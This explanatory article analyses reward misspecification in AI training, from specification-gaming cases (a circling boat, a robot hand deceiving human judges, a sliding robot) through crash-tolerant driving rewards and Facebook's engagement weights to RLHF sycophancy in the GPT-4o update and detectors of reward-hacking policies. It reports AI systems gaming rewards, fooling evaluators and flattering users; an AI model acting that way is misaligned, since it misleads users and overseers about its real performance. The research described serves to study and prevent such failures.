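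In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles near the start. If the goal is a kilometre away and each metre of approach earns one point, riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle 40 metres across earns about 40 points a lap, because the bicycle gets 40 metres closer on one half and loses nothing on the other. So 26 laps earn more than reaching the goal, and that remains true if the points per metre are doubled.

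Subtracting a point for each metre of retreat removes the incentive to circle, because a full circle then earns nothing. This is an example of *potential-based* reward shaping. Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards to guide it. It is potential-based when each extra reward equals the change in some score attached to the agent's situation, so that a loop back to the start adds up to zero, ignoring any discounting of later rewards. Krakovna and colleagues warn that other kinds of shaping can change which behaviour is best. The original bicycle reward mismeasured progress by counting advances but not retreats.

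For the boat race, the researchers used the game's own score as the reward rather than designing one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

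On this account, the score omitted finishing the race, and changing the weight on the targets would not have helped. A bonus for finishing would have worked only if it was large enough. If the human average is typical of boats that finish, then with a bonus worth 10% of that average, circling would still have scored higher than finishing, and the designers would have replaced an omission with a misweighting.

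Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. Its reward came from human judgements, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Giving more weight to the judges' approval wouldn't have helped, because the trick earned approval too. The judges needed a better view, such as a second camera angle.

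In another example, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. A reward for distance covered would count sliding too, whatever weight distance was given. Correcting the simulated physics would fix this without changing the reward. If the aim was to train a robot for the real world, the simulator mismeasured how far sliding would carry it.

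### How many crashes would a driving reward accept?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used rewards to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulators. They studied ten in detail, and for nine of those they could calculate how often a car might crash and still score better than one that never left its parking space. The calculation has three steps:

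1. Add up the reward for a successful trip, for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and for staying parked. Call these totals S, C and K.
2. Find the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same on average: K = pS + (1 − p)C.
3. Convert p into a distance. Each crash comes with p/(1 − p) successful trips and half of a failed one, so the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

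One reward function for crossing a road junction subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8. Crashing halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Driving and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. The route is only about 20 metres long, so driving scores as well as waiting even with a collision every 110 metres.

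The strictest of the nine reward functions, for driving among pedestrians, scores driving above staying parked unless the car crashes more than about once per kilometre. That is 2,000 times the rate at which drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. Under seven of the others, crashing halfway through a trip scores more than staying parked, so driving would score better even if every trip ended in a crash.

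The error is almost always a misweighted value. Eight of the nine reward functions include a penalty that applies to collisions, and the ninth was written for a racing game. By the same formula, the penalty in the junction example would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to match the drunk teenagers' record of roughly 2,000 km per collision.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is more extreme. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the increase in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number between 0 and 1. Wrecking the car completely therefore lowers the reward as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Staying parked would score higher than crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route only if the damage weight exceeded 501.

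These figures don't measure how often the trained cars crashed. A crash ends the trip, so a car trained on the CARLA reward loses about 500 points of further progress if it crashes halfway, which discourages crashing. The low penalty does more harm when safety and progress conflict, especially when the only safe choice is not to drive.

One possible defence of low crash penalties is that a beginner crashes often, so a large penalty may teach the agent never to move, and it would then never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In practice, all eight research teams that described their methods had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe this as the typical way for experts to design rewards that give frequent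 feedback. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what helps a particular system learn, so they may be far from the weight a collision deserves.

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits have no value in themselves, and a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing game, the reward fell as the car moved away from the centre of the track. The reward's designers reported that the car stayed near the centre instead of taking the best line through corners. If the car could still learn without this term in the reward, setting the term's weight to zero would remove the problem.

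### Facebook's points for anger

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen ties between users and improve their well-being. The company was also worried that people were commenting and sharing less, according to internal documents cited in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

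The new measure was a weighted sum. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An angry face counted the same as a heart and five times as much as a like.

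Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions were meaningful to them, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is different from well-being.

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reactions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new system had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The parties' accounts are self-reported, and Facebook pointed out that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

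All the reaction emojis still had the same weight in December 2019. By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of anger to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October. Staff had considered 0.5 instead and consulted the communications team about which number would be easier to defend in public.

Iyer's *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* lists the new reaction weights among several changes that Facebook made after finding that weaker incentives for engagement reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation and violent content. Iyer worked on these problems at Facebook for more than four years, so the account is informed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the anger weight from the effects of the other changes.

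The evidence about another weight is more specific. Facebook had been boosting posts that it expected people to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't approve it if it materially lowered the interaction score. In 2021, Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

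The weight on anger passes the reweighting test, because an angry reaction was worth little or nothing to users' well-being and Facebook could set its points to zero. The rest of the formula is harder to repair this way. On the 2018 scale, a thousand comments earned as much as 30,000 likes before the relationship multiplier, whether they were furious or kind. A lower comment weight would reduce the reward for both. Facebook would have needed a measure that distinguished kind comments from furious ones in order to favour them.

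### Reweighting the feed on X

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, ran something close to a reweighting test on X, formerly Twitter. X also ranks posts by a weighted sum of how likely a user is to respond in various ways. The weights it published in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system in a simulation, using posts about the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure differed between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility websites.

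Of the 2,083 sets of weights tested, 74.3% shifted exposure towards the less credible posts. A different formula worked better. It reduced a post's whole score when the system predicted too few replies and quotes, however many likes it expected. Setting the weights for likes and retweets to zero achieved only 6.9% of the improvement from that formula. The best set of weights achieved 74.6%, but it counted only quotes and would have produced a very different feed. X reduced its reply weight from 13.5 to 5 in 2026, but this change made no significant difference in the simulation.

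No term in X's sum measures credibility directly. Replies and quotes indicate it only because credible posts attract relatively more of them. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of all replies, retweets and quotes on high-credibility posts, compared with 33% on low-credibility ones. Li and Gao's formula relies on the same tendency, and even at a strict setting it cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by only about 8%. Omitting credibility therefore seems to matter more than the choice of weights.

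Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but Facebook's history is also a reason to doubt that this connection would last. When Facebook gave comments a high weight, publishers found that outrage was a good way to get them. The simulation used posts that people had already written, so it couldn't show publishers adapting to a new formula.

### Classifying the cases

| Case | Would new weights fix it? | What would fix it? | Error |
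|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | No | A test for missing items | Omission |
| Block stacking | No | Two more criteria, or a direct measure of stacking | Omission or mismeasurement |
| Bicycle | No | A penalty for moving away | Mismeasurement |
| Boat race | No, if finishing earns nothing | A large enough reward for finishing | Omission |
| Robot hand | No | A better view for the judges | Mismeasurement |
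| Sliding robot | No | Accurate physics | Mismeasurement |
| Driving rewards | Yes, for eight of nine | A much larger collision penalty | Misweighting |
| Racing car | Yes | No penalty for leaving the centre | Misweighting |
| Facebook's anger weight | Yes | A weight of zero | Misweighting |
| X's feed | Only partly | A measure of credibility | Mainly omission |

Several of these labels are open to dispute. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward, which suggests that the agent was also rewarded for the race itself. In that case, the targets had too much weight. OpenAI's account is the better guide because its researchers ran the experiment, but it leaves open whether the game gives a bonus at the finish. The bicycle's label is uncertain for the same reason. If reaching the goal earned a separate reward, Randløv and Alstrøm could in principle have set the reward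 for approaching it to zero, although the agent might then have taken far longer to find it.

In the driving and Facebook cases, the dispute is about the true objective. Someone who only wants to compare learning methods in a simulator may have no reason to penalize a simulated collision as heavily as a real one. Knox and colleagues judge the rewards by the standards of real driving, which is the right test only if the rewards are meant to train systems to drive on real roads. Facebook wanted both well-being and engagement. Five points for an angry reaction was too many if the goal was well-being, but may have been about right if the goal was to keep people active.

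### Why the tally is a poor guide to frequency or harm

Six of the ten cases are well-known stories about loopholes, and none of those six is clearly a misweighting. This doesn't show that misweighting is rare. Krakovna's introduction to the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, explains that it is meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not merely suboptimal. A boat circling in flames qualifies, but a racing car that takes corners slightly too close to the middle of the track probably doesn't, even though its reward is also wrong.

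The list also can't show how often omissions cause failure, because it doesn't count the systems whose designers omitted something and got good results anyway, as the Indian schools did when they paid teachers for only two subjects. It also leaves out loopholes that designers noticed and removed before publishing. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, and they suspect that trial and error had already eliminated them. Trial and error is less likely to catch a bad weight if the car still drives acceptably in the tests.

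The number of cases is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the loopholes occurred in games, simulators or laboratories, where the worst result was a wasted experiment. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing. Facebook's formula affected billions of people, so its errors could do far more damage, whatever their type. A fair comparison of the two errors would have to hold the setting and the optimisation pressure fixed.

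Misweighting is also easy to mistake for ordinary poor performance. If a trained car often crashes, its collision penalty may be too low, or the car may have learned badly. To tell these apart, researchers can compare the reward the car earned with what better driving would have earned. Of the eight closely studied publications that used rewards for driving habits, only three reported the trained system's total reward, so readers of the others would have struggled to make that comparison.

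Good results on other measures can also hide a bad weight. A Facebook researcher warned in November 2018 that posts with negative comments were getting more clicks. A year later, an angry reaction still counted as much as a heart, but another internal note described the new system as beneficial for most metrics.

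## What happened when researchers planted each error on purpose?

Researchers can compare the two errors more fairly in experiments than through cases like the circling boat and Facebook's formula. They can write both the true reward and a faulty proxy, train agents on the proxy, and score the agents on both. Pan and colleagues did this with nine faulty proxies.

### Nine faulty proxies

The agents worked on four simulated tasks:

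- **Traffic:** the agent controls a few self-driving cars among cars that behave like human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
- **Epidemic:** each day, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules for a population based on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Glucose:** every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
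- **Riverraid:** in this Atari game, the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They treated larger networks as applying more optimisation pressure and checked whether the true reward fell as network size increased.

| Their label | Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
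|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Misweighting | Epidemic | Harm to health penalised too little | No | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Ontological | Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
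| Ontological | Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |
| Ontological | Riverraid | Survival with little shooting replaces game score | No | No |
| Scope | Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

One of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, as did three of the four "ontological" errors and the only error of scope. Two of the harmful ontological errors are really omissions. The epidemic proxy has no term for political cost, and the glucose proxy includes the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but not the price of insulin. The third uses average speed, which is a poor measure of commute time.

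### What the larger networks did

At the highway ramp, small networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second if one of them merges, but the other nine travel at 25 if it stops on the ramp. Stopping it raises the average speed from 20 to 22.5, but its passengers never arrive. Putting more weight on average speed would only strengthen the incentive to block the ramp.

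In the epidemic task, the larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before many people were seriously ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy looked better on health and on the economy. The true reward was lower because it also included political cost, which the proxy omitted, and strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. How much this lowers the true reward depends on the weight of political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses the task and lists its weights as 10 for infections, 10 for political cost and 0.1 for the level of restrictions. The omitted value therefore had as much weight as infections, the most heavily weighted value in the proxy.

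In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) reversed the roles, using cost as the proxy and health as the true objective. Omitting health was much more worrying, because their agent sacrificed the patient's health to save money.

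The Riverraid proxy that discouraged shooting did no harm overall, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, and the frozen time counted as survival.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops "phase transitions" and warn that results from smaller networks would not have predicted them. One of the four came from the low penalty on lane changes, so a wrong weight can cause a sudden failure too. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, another kind of pressure, also lowered its true reward, while its proxy score stayed about the same.

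The harmful proxies weren't obviously bad guides to the true reward, either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward in three of the four cases they measured. The exception was the ramp task with average speed as the proxy. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start but still high. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports positive correlations in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators under ordinary starting policies, but optimising the proxies led to reward hacking. A correlation describes only the situations that the current policy reaches. Drivers who behave normally rarely park on a ramp, so data from them include few examples of what happens when a car does.

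### Which errors were easier to detect?

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. The program compares a policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people have checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals, it measures how much the two networks' action probabilities differ, then combines these differences into one score.

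The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%. One detector uses the average gap (measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence), and the other uses the range from the smallest gap to the largest (measured by Hellinger distance).

| Error | Task | Problematic policies | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
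| Misweighting | Traffic, ramp | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Misweighting | Traffic, bottleneck | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Restricted scope | Traffic, ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Mismeasurement | Traffic, ramp | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Omission | Epidemic | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

With the average gap, the misweightings were easy to detect, but the omission and the mismeasurement were not. With the range, the omission was the easiest error to detect. This may be because the larger epidemic networks acted differently on only a few important days, which an average would hide. Neither detector has information about which value is missing or misweighted, so there is little reason to expect its success to depend on the type of error.

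The percentages are also based on very few policies. The first row has only three acceptable policies, so each one appears in a third of the comparisons.

### How much can nine cases show?

If the type of error made no difference, a gap as wide as one in four against three in four would still appear about half the time by chance. (This counts gaps in either direction, with four harmful cases among the eight.)

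The count for misweighting may also be too low. The table covers only the effect of larger networks, but Pan and colleagues also trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, and its true reward rose and then fell. For the detector tests, they labelled most of the policies from both traffic misweightings as problematic, although they had marked one of those misweightings as harmless. The labels compare policies with one another, so "problematic" may only mean worse than the rest. If the Riverraid case and that traffic case both count as harmful, the total for misweighting rises from one in four to three in four, the same as for the ontological errors.

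The researchers chose the size of each weight error, and a different size could have changed the result. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows this in a small grid world where the agent should avoid pits. Falling into a pit becomes the best policy only when the reward for it exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to head for the nearest pit in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, avoiding pits would have scored higher, but the agent still went for the pit because it hadn't finished learning. An experimenter who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have blamed the reward in both cases.

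The harmless results may also reflect weak optimisation. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to improve policies. On the traffic and glucose tasks, the method found substantially better policies than standard reinforcement learning did with the same number of simulator steps. A proxy that was safe with the 2022 agents might not be safe with a stronger optimiser.

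### Does protection against wrong weights cover a missing value?

Liu and colleagues used the traffic and epidemic tasks to test a policy trained to withstand wrong weights. During training, an adversary chose the worst plausible weights for the terms in the proxy. When the researchers also let the adversary use terms that the proxy lacked, such as political cost, the policy's worst-case score fell. The worst-case score of a second policy, trained against any reward that correlated well enough with the proxy, barely fell.

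On the epidemic task's true reward, however, the first policy scored best, at −9.90, compared with −11.01 for the second policy and −12.01 for the policy that both started from. Protection against wrong weights therefore helped with this omission, even though it protected less against the worst case.

### Experiments with language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests omission in text versions of simple grid puzzles, where the visible reward leaves out a safety objective. The models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on safety even before training on the puzzles. Training on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. These models were already good enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem.

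A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. In rubric-based training, a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model this way on medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Three leading AI models compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

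About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain, and under 9% went to being correct or avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues mainly blame faults that the rubrics don't list, which would be an omission. But the low weight on the faults they do list could also have contributed. As next steps, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding criteria for specific faults, which would help separate the two explanations.

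Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, come closest to testing the two errors separately. They sorted rubric criteria for chat answers into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. Groups with more criteria, or more heavily weighted ones, dominated the reward, and each question's rubric covered two to five of the groups. They tried to fix the uneven weights by rebalancing the groups, and to fill the gaps in coverage by adding a score from a reward model trained on general preferences. The table shows average results on a chat benchmark during the last third of training. The model scored 61.8 before training.

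| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original rubric | 67.4 |
| Groups weighted equally | 64.8 |
| Groups rescaled, then weighted equally | 72.5 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Original rubric plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Rescaled groups plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Rescaled groups plus preference score, with overlap removed | 79.6 |

Equal weights alone made the result worse because the groups' scores varied by different amounts. If one group's scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 across the candidate answers and another's range from 0 to 1, equal weights give the second group five times as much influence. Rescaling each group's scores to the same spread made their effective weights equal, which raised the benchmark score by 5 points over the original rubric.

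Adding the preference score to the original rubric gained almost 11 points, and also rescaling the groups made no further difference. This suggests the missing criteria mattered more than the uneven weights. But the preference score did nearly as well without any rubric, so it may be a better overall judge of chat answers. The benchmark also measures which answers a judge prefers, which is close to what the preference score predicts.

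Rescaling the groups helped more in some subjects than in others. It raised the score by 9 points over the original rubric on a set of difficult science questions, but by only 2 points on medical questions, where the original weights were the most even.

Leaving out criteria can even help if the model can't predict which ones will be missing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric as written but scores only a random selection of its criteria. When Xia and colleagues dropped a random half of the criteria, the chat score was 2 points higher than with the full rubric.

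## What went wrong when chatbots were rewarded too much for approval and length?

The weights in a chatbot's reward model are hidden because the model learns them from many human choices between answers. Facebook's staff, by contrast, could read and change the points given to an angry reaction. If people choose flattering or long-winded answers a little too often, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training on those scores can make the chatbot habitually flattering or long-winded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

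### How a reward model gets its weights

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to trace how raters' bias reaches a chatbot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model. They study one kind of *sycophancy*, agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the false belief over one that corrects it. The formula fits those choices only if the agreeing answer scores higher than the correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

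In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the optimisation pressure. A lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, the results are:

| Pressure (β) | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
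| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raters who prefer agreement to correction only 60% of the time can produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees. This example assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get the same lower score. When scores vary within each group, weak optimization pressure increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average, but the effect of strong pressure depends more on the few highest-scoring answers.

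Corrections can score higher on average even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. This happens, for example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the strong preference for correction in that pair outweighs the slight preference for agreement in the other nine.

Raters may favour agreement with the user because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters favoured answers matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal it.

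A reward model can also weight a quality differently than its raters do. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many reward functions fit the same set of choices, however large the set. If better answers also tend to be longer, the choices may not show whether the raters wanted better answers or longer ones.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated such qualities by using a language model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected people's votes on 100 pairs for each feature. On average, people tended slightly to prefer the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while a reward model tended to score the answer with more of it higher (+0.36).

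The training data may explain part of this gap. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the tested reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on such data can learn to favour both features, whether or not they caused the raters' choices.

### A small example of true and spurious reward

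The formula r = αq + (1 − α)s splits a learned reward into true acceptability q and a spurious feature s. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* works through an example with three possible answers and α = 0.6:

| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability (q) | Spurious feature (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
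| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743. Under strong enough pressure, it falls to 0.4 because the model gives C, the answer with the highest reward, almost every time. This happens even though, before training, the reward correlates positively with acceptability and correctly ranks A above B, the two answers that make up 98% of the output at that point.

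Moderate pressure would have helped, because average acceptability first climbs to about 0.86 as probability moves from B to A, before C takes over. A slightly higher α would also have helped. A scores higher than C whenever α is above about 0.615, so raising α from 0.6 to 0.62 makes A, the best answer, score highest. Since changing the weight fixes the problem, it counts as a misweighting under the reweighting test.

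### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

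Adding a reward signal can change which answer wins even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone, and still wins by 11 to 10.5 if the ratings count half as much. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 14.

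Thumbs ratings come from the same person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent raters, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to approve of answers that share it. They have not tested the conjecture.

Before launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard test sets looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

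The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures resemble the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

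### Why this is close to a pure misweighting

OpenAI already had a reward signal that discouraged sycophancy, and its published guidelines for model behaviour included avoiding it. The earlier mix of signals had produced a more balanced model. On OpenAI's account, then, the designers could have prevented much of the problem by giving thumbs ratings less weight, or none.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the reward signals, and it restored the whole previous model instead of retraining the new one with a different weight on the thumbs signal. The improvement after the rollback therefore can't show how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

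The reward arguably also left out long-term effects on users. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, and that it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, not whether a month of reassurance has made them more dependent on the chatbot or more confident in a bad plan. The earlier reward may also have lacked a direct measure of these effects, but its primary signal may have given users some indirect protection, much as rewarding a smooth ride protects parcels. If so, users lost that protection when the signal lost influence.

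The omission was clearer in the tests than in the reward. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't made this research part of its launch process. A test for sycophancy could have stopped the release, though it wouldn't have changed the weights.

### How much harm did it do?

Users quickly complained about the flattery, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI completely withdrew the model about five days after first releasing it, while Facebook took more than two years to cut the weight of its angry face reaction. ChatGPT's error was easy to see because a user could spot flattery in a single reply, whereas the effect of Facebook's weight emerged from what thousands of publishers chose to post. OpenAI also had an earlier model ready to restore.

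ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even five days could matter. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

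That test shows what the model would say to a vulnerable person, but nobody in it came to harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, prompted by a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them spiralling, links the update to wider concern about chatbots that endorse harmful statements. Such cases are a serious reason for concern, but they can't show how many people this update harmed, or how many of the same conversations would have gone just as badly with the previous version. The harm was plausible and possibly grave for a few people, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

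### Does longer still score higher?

Wordiness is less alarming than flattery but has been a problem for longer. Older reward models often gave longer answers higher scores, so developers started correcting for length. Some developers now favor short answers too much.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). If length had no influence, a reward model would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, so padding could make a correct answer lose to a shorter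 wrong one.

A simple correlation between length and score can hide this. Across the varied answers in a standard test set, the correlation was still 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer answers can score higher because they contain more useful material, even when the reward model penalises padding.

The same caution applies to evidence that length bias is mild. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with an expected 20% if length made no difference. Length wasn't the main factor, but these figures don't show how the reward model would score pure padding.

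Language models that act as judges also differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When a shorter answer was worse because it had been cut off, all five usually recognised that the longer one was better, with accuracies between 88% and 100%.

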